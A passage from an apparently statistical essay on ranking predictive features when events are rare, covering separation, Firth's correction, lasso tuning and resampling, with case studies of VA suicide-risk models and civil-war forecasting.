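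Experimenters can easily confuse the effect of class imbalance with the effect of having few events. Caraker and colleagues claim that class imbalance makes rankings less stable, based on a simulation with 20 pairs of correlated features. The order was unstable for 7 pairs when the two outcomes were equally common, 19 when one was three times as common as the other, and all 20 when it was five times as common. But if they kept the total number of records fixed, the number of events also fell, and that alone could explain much of the result.

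### Separation and Firth's correction

Sometimes no events occur among a feature's carriers. In the example, this happens to 37% of the useless features, and to the real one 5% of the time. The lower the model then sets the carriers' risk, the better it fits them, so the best coefficient is minus infinity. Statisticians call this separation, where a feature or combination of features perfectly predicts the outcome for some or all records. In practice, the software stops at a large negative number. Ranking the 500 useless features by the size of their unpenalised coefficients would therefore put about 184 of them at the top, all apparently protective.

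*Nomogram for postoperative pathological stratification*, a study of thyroid cancer, had this problem with a marker found in only 40 patients. Bootstrap samples gave odds ratios above a billion.

Firth's correction keeps the coefficients finite by maximising

log-likelihood + ½ log |I(β)|

where |I(β)| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. As a coefficient heads towards infinity, this determinant falls towards zero and its logarithm towards minus infinity, so the maximum is at a finite value. For a single yes/no feature, the correction amounts to adding half a person to each of the four counts a, b, c and d. With no events among the carriers, the odds ratio becomes 0.49 instead of zero.

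A lasso penalty also keeps the coefficient finite, but its size then depends on the penalty. Suppose the analyst codes the feature as 0 or 1 and adds k × |β| to the total error, rather than the average. The lasso then gives the ordinary odds ratio calculated after moving k events into or out of the carrier group, towards the number expected if the feature had no effect. *The Limit Imbalanced Logistic Regression by Binary Predictors* (Runge, 2017) similarly describes the lasso for extremely imbalanced data as a shift in the features' average values among the events.

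| Events among 1,000 carriers | Chance if the feature triples risk | Chance if it has no effect | Odds ratio, no penalty | Firth | Lasso, k = 0.5 | Lasso, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 37% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 16% | 37% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 23% | 18% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 22% | 6% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 16% | 2% | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

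At k = 0.5, a feature with three events ranks above a feature with none, because the feature with none has an odds ratio of 0.50, which is only as strong as an odds ratio of 2. At k = 0.1, on the same data, the feature with no events has an odds ratio of 0.10 and ranks above even a feature with four events. Ranking by order of entry avoids this reversal, because the feature with three events enters when k falls to about 2 and the one with none enters at about 1.

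Firth's correction ranks a feature with three events above one with none, without any tuning, but it can't supply missing information. *Beyond Traditional Prognostic Scores* applied it to four risk scores for a severe soft-tissue infection, with only four deaths in the data, and reports odds ratios of 27.0, 20.5, 12.6 and 3.0 for high values of the scores. The 95% intervals run from 2.2 to 3,858 for the top score and from 1.1 to 1,768 for the third, so the order of the top three means very little. The study also chose its cut-offs using the same patients, which tends to make associations look stronger.

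Separation is common when there are few events and strong predictors. *To tune or not to tune* (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) found it in up to 85% of simulated datasets in its worst scenario, which had 100 records, about ten events and five real predictors with strong effects.

A traditional rule is to have at least ten events per predictor, and newer formulas aim to improve on it. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one widely used formula with ten predictors and a 5% event rate. When the predictors were strong, the formula recommended 652 records, or about 33 events. At that size, 49.7% of unpenalised fits gave warnings of separation-like behaviour, such as predicted risks below one in a million. With weaker predictors, the formula recommended 3,494 records and there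 were no such warnings. Strong predictors therefore don't justify using fewer events when the goal is to interpret the coefficients.

### Choosing λ with few events

Since the penalty can decide the order, it matters how well cross-validation chooses λ when events are few. Šinkovec and colleagues show how badly it can go wrong with two small datasets. Each has 100 people and one yes/no feature:

| | Events without the feature | Events with the feature | λ chosen | Ridge coefficient | Firth coefficient |
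|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 80 | 0.000001 | no meaningful value | 1.70 |
| Dataset 2 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 80 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The datasets differ in one person's outcome, but cross-validation chose the smallest available λ for dataset 1 and the largest for dataset 2. It left out one person at a time and predicted that person's outcome from the rest. In dataset 1, an unpenalised model correctly gives everyone without the feature a risk of zero. A penalty would pull those predictions up towards the average and make them worse, so cross-validation chose almost no penalty. In dataset 2, only one person without the feature had the event. When that person is left out, the unpenalised model gives them a risk of zero, which produces an enormous error that only heavy shrinkage reduces.

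When Šinkovec and colleagues repeated the process that generated these datasets 1,000 times, cross-validation chose the smallest λ in 14.3% of cases. In a larger simulation of 72 scenarios with 1,000 datasets each, they knew the true coefficients and risks, so they could calculate the best λ for every dataset. The λ chosen by cross-validation was mostly negatively correlated with the best λ, so the datasets that needed the most shrinkage tended to get the least. This makes sense because a feature that looks too strong by chance also looks strong in the held-out records, which come from the same sample.

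They recommend fixing λ in advance from a judgement about plausible effects. For instance, λ = 2 in their notation corresponds to a 95% belief that the odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation increase lies between ¼ and 4. Fixing λ this way gave more accurate coefficients than tuning it, but it did worse when the data contained noise features. A λ chosen to suit strong effects can also shrink weak ones too little.

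Cross-validation's error measure also matters. If it counts wrong yes/no predictions, a model with no features can always predict "no" and be right 99.9% of the time in the example of 100,000 people. *Bayesian model selection in logistic regression* (2015) reports that choosing a lasso's λ this way worked poorly in data on adverse drug reactions, and that a better value was very hard to identify by other means.

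Šinkovec and colleagues studied ridge regression, but suspected that the lasso would have similar problems. *Investigating the instability of variable selection in Lasso-penalized Cox proportional hazards models* (Dobies and Huscher, 2026) supports this, using data on 638 older adults, 178 of whom died or had a cardiovascular event. Dobies and Huscher fitted a lasso version of the Cox model, which predicts how soon an event happens, with 20 candidate predictors. They repeated the cross-validation 500 times, changing only the random assignment of people to folds, and the number of predictors in the final model ranged from 3 to 16. In one model with 16 predictors, the logarithm of a blood protein called AZGP1 had the largest coefficient, but a model with three predictors left it out. More than a quarter of the people in this study had the event, so the problem can arise even when events are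 not rare.

With fewer events, cross-validation may select no predictors. *Beyond binary*, a study of oral cancer, had 11 events and eight candidate predictors, and the λ with the lowest error set every coefficient to zero. The study instead ranked predictors by how often they were selected across 500 resamples, and called those selected at least half the time stable. One predictor was selected in 53.2% of resamples and another in 49.8%. Random variation from using 500 resamples is about two percentage points, so the cut-off separated two predictors that are barely distinguishable in these data.

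Fixing λ does not make the selection stable either. In *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*, Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026) applied the lasso to data on 144 breast cancer patients, with 48 events and 70 genes, and it selected four genes. They then simulated 500 new sets of outcomes from a model containing only those four genes, which made them the correct selection in the simulated data. Run on each set with the original λ, the lasso selected exactly those four genes in three simulations (0.6%). Each of the four was selected in between 48.6% and 78.4% of simulations.

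### Merging rare features

A feature can be too rare to rank even when the outcome is common. Yan and Bien (2018), in *Rare Feature Selection in High Dimensions*, predict hotel ratings from the adjectives in more than 200,000 TripAdvisor reviews. Over 95% of the 7,787 adjectives appear in fewer than 5% of the reviews. A word like "ghastly" is very informative about a review, but few reviewers use it.

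If a yes/no feature is present in a fixed number of records, its least-squares coefficient provably does not converge to the true value, however many records without the feature the analyst adds. Only the records with the feature show how the outcome differs when it is present, and their random errors do not average away if their number stays fixed.

They also construct a case where the lasso fails at every λ. Each feature is present in exactly one record, so each coefficient depends on a single noisy outcome. A λ low enough to keep all the real features also lets in noise. In large samples, the probability of selecting exactly the right features with the right signs is at most about 37% for any λ. Merging the features that have equal effects lets the lasso average over many records, and with a suitable λ the probability then goes to 1.

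The analyst rarely knows which features to merge, so Yan and Bien use a tree that places similar features on nearby branches. For adjectives, they build the tree from a separate body of text, which puts "horrid" and "hideous" close together. Each point in the tree has a number, and a feature's coefficient is the sum of the numbers on the path from the root to that feature. When the numbers below a branching point are all zero, the features below it share one coefficient, which is equivalent to adding them into a single feature.

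Merging would help in the example of 100,000 people if ten similar features, each with 1,000 different carriers, all tripled the risk. The merged feature would have about 25 events among its 10,000 carriers, compared with ten if the features had no effect, and chance alone would produce 25 or more only about once in 20,000 samples. But if just one of the ten mattered, the merged feature would raise the risk by only 20%, and the real effect would be harder to find than before merging. Even when merging works, the model ranks groups, so a doctor can't use the ranking to see which of the ten features matters most.

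### Undersampling, copying and weighting

Analysts often respond to rare events by balancing the data. They delete non-events, copy events, or give events more weight in the error.

Deleting non-events at random changes the intercept but not the other coefficients. If the analyst keeps a share π₀ of the non-events, the odds of the event rise by a factor of 1/π₀ for every case, which adds the same amount to every prediction on the log-odds scale. Keeping 1% of the non-events, for example, raises the intercept by 4.6, and adding log π₀ to the fitted intercept corrects it. Wang proves that in large samples the other coefficients stay centred on their true values, and that they lose no precision if the remaining non-events still far outnumber the events.

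For a rare feature, though, what counts as "far outnumber" depends on how many carriers there are. In the example, keeping 10% of the non-events raises the standard error of the log odds ratio only from 0.587 to about 0.595. Keeping just 100 non-events leaves about one carrier without the event and doubles the standard error to about 1.2.

Wang's results apply to models without a penalty. With a lasso, balancing can change the ranking. The first yes/no feature enters the model when λ falls below

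s(1 − s) × (q₁ − q₀) / (standard deviation of the feature)

where s is the share of records with an event, and q₁ and q₀ are the shares of events and non-events that have the feature. In the full data, s(1 − s) is about 0.001, and in balanced data it is 0.25. The same λ is therefore about 250 times weaker relative to the data after balancing, and a value taken from the full data would keep nearly every feature.

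Choosing a new λ fixes this, but the order can still change because balancing also affects the standard deviations. Suppose a second feature is present in half of all people and raises the risk by 40%. The table leaves out s(1 − s), which is the same for both features.

| | Rare feature, triples risk | Common feature, raises risk by 40% | Enters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 0.195 | 0.167 | rare |
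| Balanced data | 0.140 | 0.167 | common |

Carriers of the rare feature make up a larger share of the balanced data, so the feature's standard deviation rises from 0.099 to 0.139 and its entry score falls. Neither feature's effect on risk has changed. The analyst can prevent the reversal by standardising with the standard deviations from the full data. Weighting the events also reverses the order if the software uses the weights to compute standard deviations.

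If the analyst copies events before cross-validation, copies of the same event can end up in both the training and the test records. Models that memorise individual events then score better, which lowers the chosen λ.

SMOTE, a popular alternative to copying, creates artificial events by blending the features of similar real ones. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, notes that this distorts the distribution of features among the events, so correcting the intercept does not fully repair the predicted risks. The same distortion could also alter a feature ranking.

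Little direct evidence exists on how often balancing changes feature rankings. *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2023) describes earlier studies with mixed results, each based on only one or two datasets. *K-IPO* (2026) proposes accepting artificial events only if they preserve the feature ranking from the original data. This prevents balancing from adding errors to the ranking, but it also preserves any errors that came from estimating the original ranking on a handful of events.

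### AUC and precision

Researchers often defend a feature ranking by saying that the model predicts well. They usually measure this with the AUC, as Haury and colleagues did for gene signatures. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random event above a random non-event. When events are rare, a model can have a high AUC even though most of its warnings are false.

If a model has an AUC of 0.90 and its scores follow bell curves with equal spread in people with and without the event, a cut-off that flags 10% of the people without the event will flag about 70% of those with it.

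| Events among 100,000 people | Events flagged | Non-events flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 44% |
| 100 | 70 | 9,990 | 0.7% |

Precision is the share of flagged people who have the event. It falls from 44% to 0.7% although the AUC is 0.90 in both rows, because the AUC is calculated from pairs of one event and one non-event and so doesn't depend on how common events are. A precision of 0.7% is still seven times the average risk, so the model may be useful for deciding who gets a cheap and harmless intervention, but not a costly one.

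The AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are correct, since doubling every risk leaves the order of people unchanged. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews evidence that balancing the data makes models overestimate risk substantially, generally without raising the AUC. None of the 71 empirical studies it examined reports whether predicted risks match actual ones. Liu, however, found across five datasets that SMOTE's benefits for tree models usually outweighed a small loss of accuracy in the predicted risks. Undersampling did much more damage when events were very rare.

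AUC and precision don't test the order of the features, because both depend only on the predicted risks. The feature that triples the risk has an AUC of only 0.51 by itself, since 97% of the events occur in people who don't have it. Replacing it with one of the 40 useless features that look just as strong would therefore lower the AUC of the full model by about 0.01 at most. With 100 events, the standard error of an AUC near 0.90 is between 0.01 and 0.02, so a test on new patients would probably not detect the swap.

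The same thing happens in the studies of tuning. Dobies and Huscher measured prediction with the C-index, a version of the AUC for data on when events happen. It was 0.685 for the model with three predictors and 0.694 for the one with 16. Šinkovec and colleagues found no considerable difference in the C-index between methods, even though some methods produced very inaccurate coefficients.

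## Published rankings of predictors for suicide and civil war

A model that predicts well can still rank its features badly, so any conclusion drawn from a published ranking needs its own evidence. Authors may conclude that a feature is a predictor, meaning that it helps to forecast the outcome, or a risk factor, meaning that people who have it go on to have the outcome more often. They may also conclude that it is a cause, meaning that changing it would change the risk, or only that the model uses it. Research on suicide and civil war contains all four claims, and authors sometimes move from one to another without new evidence.

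### The REACH VET model

The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) treats about six million veterans a year. Since 2017, its REACH VET programme has used a statistical model to decide which of them should get extra help to prevent suicide. Every month, the model scores everyone who has had VHA care in the past two years. According to *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, the programme identifies patients entering the top 0.1% of scores at each of 141 facilities. Staff then contact these patients and review their treatment.

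In *Developing a practical suicide risk prediction model for targeting high‐risk patients*, Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017) replaced an earlier model with 381 predictors with a penalised logistic regression that has 61. Their data covered all 6,360 VHA patients who died by suicide in fiscal years 2009 to 2011 and a 1% sample of patients alive at matching times (2,112,008 records). That is about 17 suicides per original predictor and 104 per final predictor, so sampling error is a smaller problem here than in most of the studies described so far.

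McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), says the department used stepwise regression, which adds one predictor at a time, to decide how many predictors to keep, and an elastic net to select the 61 predictors. Kessler called the method a lasso in an interview for Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). The two accounts are compatible if the elastic net's penalty was entirely or almost entirely lasso.

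McCarthy's reasons for using fewer predictors are faster computation, less overfitting and problems with correlated measures. These are good reasons for a forecasting tool, but they apply whether or not the 61 predictors are the true risk factors. Some of the 61 are also near-duplicates. Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) refitted the model to 2021 data in *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* and found a perfect correlation between the number of days on which a patient used any health service and the number of days with outpatient care. They dropped the first because an unpenalised model can't determine how to split the weight between perfectly correlated features.

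The model with 61 predictors identified about as large a share of the suicides as the one with 381, at the cut-offs the VHA cared about. Several other machine learning algorithms that Kessler and colleagues tried did about as well. The best was Bayesian additive regression trees, which adds up many small decision trees. The 1% of veterans with the highest predicted risk in that model accounted for 10.7% of suicides, and the top 5% for 28.1%. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer one model's ranking of predictors to another's.

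The predictors in the deployed model include recent suicide attempts, emergency room visits, diagnoses such as depression and bipolar disorder, and certain prescribed medications. These predictors are not necessarily causes. A medication can predict suicide because doctors prescribe it to patients who are already at high risk, and in that case stopping it could be dangerous. Kessler's own claim in the interview is about prediction. He says the VA could do a better job with far fewer variables.

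*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) tested the 61-predictor model on five months of data from 2018. In an average month, 179 of 6.3 million patients died by suicide, including 3.4 of the 6,276 in the high-risk group (the top 0.1%). Patients in that group died by suicide at 19 times the rate of other patients, so the predictors clearly carry information. But 98.1% of the suicides were outside the group, so a list of the features that put patients in it gives little information about most of the veterans who die by suicide.

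### What the model leaves out

The Fuller Project's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024) reported that the 61 variables include "divorced and male" and "widowed and male" but no similar term for any group of women. They also leave out intimate partner violence and military sexual trauma. About one in three women and one in fifty men report military sexual trauma when the VA screens them. The charity Disabled American Veterans had already criticised the model for omitting military sexual trauma and for using male veterans as its baseline, according to Government Executive (2024).

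Matthew Miller, the VA's director of suicide prevention, told the Fuller Project that the department had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, but left it out because others predicted suicide better. He also said that divorce and the death of a spouse predicted suicide among men but not among women.

The model does not use military sexual trauma, but we can't conclude from the omission that the trauma is unrelated to suicide. RAND's *Suicide Among Veterans* notes that VHA patients who screen positive for it have elevated suicide rates. The model could omit it despite this association if depression, past attempts and other predictors in the model already carry much of the same information.

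The selection method also gives little weight to predictors that help mainly in forecasting suicide among women. According to the Fuller Project's article, women are about 9% of the people the VA serves, and male veterans have a higher suicide rate than female veterans, so women probably account for a small share of the 6,360 deaths. Cross-validation adds up errors over everyone, so a predictor that greatly improves the forecasts for women would hardly change the total, just as deleting a rare clotting disorder hardly changed the hospital model's error.

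Small numbers also weaken the claim that divorce matters only for men. Suppose women accounted for 5% of the deaths, a third of the people who died were divorced, and divorce raised the odds of suicide by 20% in both sexes. The estimated effect would typically be nearly seven standard errors from zero for men but only 1.5 for women. An analyst would keep "divorced and male" and drop "divorced and female" even though the effects were identical.

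The article says that the programme "ignores" survivors of sexual violence. The model's inputs do leave them out, but the model may still flag them. Harris and colleagues found that veterans who had recently been in contact with the criminal legal system made up only 0.8% of patients but 11.8% of the high-risk group, even though the model has no input for legal involvement. They were flagged more often because other features in the model are more common among them. The same may happen with survivors of sexual trauma, but someone would have to count how many the model flags and compare that with their actual risk. The VA declined to give the Fuller Project data on the veterans it had flagged.

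### Predictors that added nothing

Meerwijk and colleagues tested whether information specific to legal-involved veterans would improve the model. They used five months of data from 2021 and predicted suicide attempts and deaths together, because there were too few deaths to predict separately. In an average month, 176 of about 42,500 legal-involved veterans attempted or died by suicide within 30 days, roughly ten times the rate among all VHA patients.

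Despite that difference, adding a yes/no feature for legal involvement did not change the model's accuracy. Meerwijk and colleagues then tried four predictors that clinicians had suggested: family discord, severe pain, a positive result on a standard suicide screening questionnaire, and a past suicide attempt that caused injury. For each version of the model, they looked at the roughly 672 legal-involved veterans with the highest scores.

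| Model | Flagged veterans who had the outcome | Share of cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all patients | 11.7% (about 79) | 55.1% |
| Trained on legal-involved veterans | 12.4% (about 83) | 52.7% |
| The same, with four more predictors | 12.1% (about 81) | 53.6% |

The four predictors made the model slightly worse, by about two people a month. This doesn't show that clinicians were wrong about them.

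The difference is well within sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for the second row runs from about 76 to 91 people, so a modest improvement or loss would be hard to detect. The count also misses some improvements. If a new predictor correctly raises a veteran's estimated risk from the 40th percentile to the 80th, the veteran still isn't among the top 672, so the count stays the same.

The drop probably occurred because logistic regression is fitted to maximise the likelihood rather than the number of cases among the top 672, so a model that fits better overall can do slightly worse on that count. Overfitting can't explain the drop, because Meerwijk and colleagues scored each model on the same data they had used to train it. Adding predictors to an ordinary logistic regression can't worsen its fit to the training data, as measured by the likelihood, because the software could always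 give the new predictors coefficients of zero.

Redundancy is another reason for caution. The original model already includes suicide attempts, and attempts that caused injury are a subset of these. A veteran with a positive screening result probably also has a relevant diagnosis or prescription on record. The test therefore measures the four predictors' association with the outcome conditional on the predictors already in the model, and their marginal association could still be strong.

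The measurements may also have missed what clinicians had in mind. Family discord counted only if someone had entered one of five diagnosis codes in the previous month, so discord that a clinician heard about but did not code would count as absent. Meerwijk and colleagues suggest trying other ways of measuring the four predictors. Clinicians may respond to a positive screen by providing more care. If that care works, the screen will look less predictive than it would have without the extra care.

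### Version 2.0

According to McCarthy, the VHA began using a new version of the model in June 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes it as an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. The new version uses 650 predictors, including characteristics of the area where a veteran lives. Its developers used data on more than seven million veterans from 2016 to 2019. The laboratory reports that the new version identifies more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups.

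Government Executive reports that version 2.0 includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, which the earlier version lacked. Their addition does not mean that either became more dangerous. The developers changed the candidate features, the training data and the type of model, and any of these changes can affect which features a model contains. The old list of 61 features therefore no longer describes the model that the VHA uses, and a new list cannot simply be read from the coefficients because an ensemble has no single set of them.

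It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the more complicated method. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) compared simple and complex models on 25.8 million visits by 3.1 million patients in seven health systems. For suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit to a mental health specialist, a logistic regression with about 100 predictors had an AUC of 0.848, and an ensemble with about 1,500 predictors had an AUC of 0.858. An attempt followed 10.4% of the visits that the regression placed in the top 1% of risk, and 11.1% of those that the ensemble placed there.

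*Predicting suicides among US Army soldiers after leaving active service* (2024) reports a similar result for 800,579 former soldiers, 2,084 of whom died by suicide. A lasso distinguished those who died from those who didn't as well as an ensemble did, except when predicting over the shortest periods. A health system can reasonably choose the lasso because it is easier to run and check.

### Screening answers and the Army lasso

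A feature can also be a strong sign of risk and still contribute little to a prediction model. The US Army asks soldiers about suicidal thoughts at an annual health assessment. Naifeh, Edwards and colleagues (2025) studied about a million of these assessments in *Predicting suicide attempts among US Army soldiers* and found that 95% of suicide attempts in the following six months were by soldiers who had denied being suicidal. They concluded that the questions had limited value for screening.

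This conclusion is about how many cases the questions detect, and a soldier who answers yes may still be at much higher risk than other soldiers. If 1% of soldiers said yes and accounted for the other 5% of attempts, their risk would be about five times that of everyone else, so a doctor should take the answer seriously. McCarthy describes the same pattern among veterans. Answering yes to a question about suicidal thoughts was associated with a higher risk of suicide, but 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had answered no.

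Naifeh and colleagues then fitted a lasso to the assessments and a wide range of Army administrative records. The model had an AUC of 0.794 on test data, and the 25% of soldiers with the highest predicted risk accounted for 69.5% of attempts. The researchers propose using its risk score to decide who is eligible for a preventive programme. For that purpose, the score has to identify soldiers at higher risk, but no individual feature has to be a cause or have a stable rank.

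### A ranking that comes with a warning

Jankowsky, Steger and Schroeders (2023) published an unusually careful ranking in *Predicting Lifetime Suicide Attempts in a Community Sample of Adolescents*. They used a British survey of 7,347 seventeen-year-olds, 502 of whom said they had attempted suicide. They fitted elastic nets to three sets of variables, each containing between 357 and 496, and repeated this on 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets. They ranked features by average standardised coefficient.

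They then advise readers not to give the order much weight, because the differences between features were often small. A comparison with boosted trees supports this advice, since the two models' rankings broadly overlap in which features are useful but differ in their exact order. Of the elastic net's top ten features, six, seven or nine were also in the trees' top ten, depending on the set of variables, and all ten were in the trees' top 50.

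Averaging over 100 divisions makes the coefficients more stable, but all the divisions come from the same 7,347 adolescents. Each training set contains 80% of them, so any two training sets share about 80% of their members. The averages therefore don't show how much the ranking would change in another sample.

Jankowsky and colleagues use "predict" in a purely statistical sense, without implying a cause or even a strict order in time. When they included everything measured at 17, cutting or stabbing oneself ranked first and taking an overdose third. The outcome was whether the adolescent had ever hurt themselves on purpose in an attempt to end their life. Some adolescents were probably describing the same event in both answers, and a predictor that partly records the outcome will rank highly.

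The list also depends on which questions the survey included. Questions about feelings in the past 30 days appeared in the top ten only for the last set of variables, which was the first to include them. Jankowsky and colleagues attribute part of the shift in importance between ages to such changes in the questions rather than to development.

They also compared the first elastic net, which used only data from age 14, with a rule that flagged everyone who had reported self-harm at that age. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for people with and without the outcome, was 0.76, against 0.74 for the rule. But the model identified 69% of those who reported an attempt, compared with 59% for the rule. The lower-ranked features are therefore useful together, even though these data can't be used to rank them reliably. Jankowsky and colleagues suggest the leading groups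 of features as candidates for screening questionnaires, which fits their evidence because the suggestion is about prediction.

### Testing features on the data that selected them

In many medical papers, researchers use a lasso to choose features, then put them into an ordinary logistic regression and report which are statistically significant. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a suicide risk prediction model for hospitalized adolescents with depression*, did this with data on 229 patients at a hospital in Shanxi, China, 121 of whom had previously attempted suicide. They trained the model on 161 patients and kept 68 for testing. The lasso selected seven features, and six were significant in the regression: gender, parents' relationship, frequency of social contact, self-harm, experiences of loss, and sleep duration.

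The p-values in such a regression are too small, because they take no account of the lasso having already searched for features that look strong in these patients. A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. If features are standardised and uncorrelated, the lasso keeps those whose correlation with the outcome is larger than

λ / √(s(1 − s))

where s is the share of patients with the outcome. Zhao and colleagues report λ = 0.076, and 86 of their 161 training patients had attempted suicide, so the cut-off is a correlation of about 0.152. A useless feature has a true correlation of zero, and its correlation in a sample of 161 has a standard error of 0.079. The lasso therefore keeps a useless feature if it happens to be more than 1.93 standard errors from zero, which has a probability of 5.3%.

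Zhao and colleagues list about 100 patient features. If all of them were useless, the lasso would keep about five by chance. A feature then counts as significant in the regression if its coefficient is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is almost the same cut-off as the lasso's. So about 94% of the useless features that the lasso keeps would be significant, whereas only 5% of them should be in a valid test at the 5% level.

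In this simple case, the p-values are easy to correct. The ordinary p-value is the chance that a useless feature would look at least this strong. Dividing it by 0.053 gives the relevant figure, which is the chance that a useless feature would look this strong *given that it got past the lasso*. Statisticians call this approach selective inference. For gender, the reported p-value of 0.015 becomes about 0.28, which is weak evidence. For self-harm, the reported value is below 0.001, so the corrected one is below 0.02. These numbers are approximate, because the real features are correlated and the regression tested them jointly, but the evidence for self-harm remains stronger than the evidence for gender.

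Selection also exaggerates effect sizes. The lasso is more likely to select a feature with a modest true effect in samples where that effect looks strong by chance, and the unpenalised regression then does not shrink the inflated estimate.

The cleanest remedy is to choose the features on some patients and test them on others. Zhao and colleagues held back 68 patients but used them only to measure prediction, and that group is probably too small to test the features as well. Gender, for example, had an odds ratio of 2.91 (95% interval 1.25 to 7.07). With 68 patients, the interval would be about one and a half times as wide on the log scale, so even if the true odds ratio were 2.91, the result would be significant only about a third of the time.

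The model predicted better than chance in the test patients, with an AUC of 0.723 (95% interval 0.601 to 0.845), compared with 0.839 in the training patients. This supports the set of features as a whole but doesn't show that each one belongs in it.

The reported odds ratios also make a poor ranking. Self-harm has an odds ratio of 1.06, far below gender's 2.91, but the 1.06 is per point on a questionnaire. The scores of the middle half of patients span 24 points, and the odds rise about fourfold over that range.

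Zhao and colleagues present their model as a way to assess suicide risk and tailor interventions, but it predicts whether a patient had already attempted suicide. They measured sleep and social contact in the first week of the hospital stay, so a patient may have been sleeping badly or avoiding friends because of a recent attempt. The study therefore can't show that these features precede attempts, as risk factors must, let alone that improving a patient's sleep would prevent an attempt.

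### Civil war

Political scientists have argued over the same problems in research on civil war. Their data usually have one record per country per year, and the outcome is whether a war began. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) re-examined two influential models, one by Fearon and Laitin (2003) and one by Collier and Hoeffler (2004). For each variable, they compared its statistical significance with how much worse the model's predictions became when they left it out.

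A variable's statistical significance often didn't match its contribution to prediction. Some highly significant variables contributed almost nothing, and most of the predictive power came from a country's income per person and population size. With a cut-off of 50% predicted probability, the Fearon and Laitin model predicted none of the wars. Wars began in fewer than 2% of the country-years in its data, so a model could rank countries by risk quite well without ever predicting a probability above 50%.

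A variable can be statistically significant but of little use for prediction, because significance depends much more on the amount of data than predictive value does. In the earlier example, a feature triples the risk for 1% of people. With 1,000 events among a million people, its estimated effect would be about six standard errors from zero, but its AUC by itself would be only 0.51.

Ward, Greenhill and Bakke object to policy advice that rests on statistical significance alone. They are right if the goal is to forecast wars, but their comparison is less informative about causes. Suppose that bad roads make rebellion easier and that nearly all poor countries have bad roads. Leaving roads out of the model would barely affect its predictions, because income carries almost the same information, yet building roads might still prevent wars. Population, by contrast, predicts well, but a government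 can't do much with the knowledge that large countries have more civil wars.

Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset Data*, compared a random forest with ordinary, Firth-corrected and lasso-penalised logistic regression. They reported that the forest predicted wars much more accurately than any of the regressions, and concluded that the weaker predictions were due to the regression models themselves. If so, the forest's ranking of predictors would seem to deserve more attention than rankings from the regressions.

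Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2019), in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, could not reproduce the result when they applied cross-validation correctly. They criticised using a single round of cross-validation both to choose a model's settings and to report its accuracy. The chosen settings score best partly by luck, so their score overstates the model's accuracy, for the same reason that the features in the Shanxi study look too significant. In both cases, the remedy is to measure accuracy on records that were not used to make the choice.

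Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, also found that Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values using the training and test records together, which let information leak from one to the other. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in several other papers that claimed an advantage for complex models of civil war. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

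Leakage can distort a ranking as well as an accuracy score. If the method for filling in missing values uses the outcome, each filled-in value contains information about whether a war began. A variable with many missing values then gains more of this information than one with complete records, and it can rank higher because of its missing data.

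## Using a sparse model to explain a different trained model

After researchers corrected the errors in the civil war studies, simple and complex models predicted wars about equally well. Whether a simple model's feature ranking also describes the complex model depends on how the analyst connects the two. An analyst can fit a lasso to the same outcomes as the complex model, use a lasso to choose the complex model's inputs, or fit a lasso to the complex model's outputs. People often confuse these practices, but they support very different conclusions.

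### Fitting a lasso to the same outcomes

In the hospital example, the analyst fitted the lasso without using the boosted trees' predictions. If the hospital replaced the trees with a model that used only age, the lasso's ranking would stay the same, so the ranking alone can't show which features the trees use.

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) shows how a model fitted to outcomes can mislead readers about a different trained model. Tan and colleagues studied a Chicago Police score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The published data had 16 features, and the police said that the score used eight of them. They fitted two models of the same type, one to the scores and one to the actual outcomes. The model fitted to the scores gave weight only to those eight features, while the model fitted to the outcomes also gave weight to the unused ones. Anyone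 who used the outcome model to explain the score would have wrongly concluded that the score relied on the unused features. This could be a serious mistake, because race and sex are among them.

Two models can also agree in their predictions without relying on the same inputs. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes/no questions about short passages. For each pair of models, they measured how well one model's log-odds for the answer predicted the other's. They then deleted one sentence at a time and compared how far each deletion moved the two models' log-odds. The median r² was 0.72 for the answers' log-odds but 0.45 for the effects of deletions.

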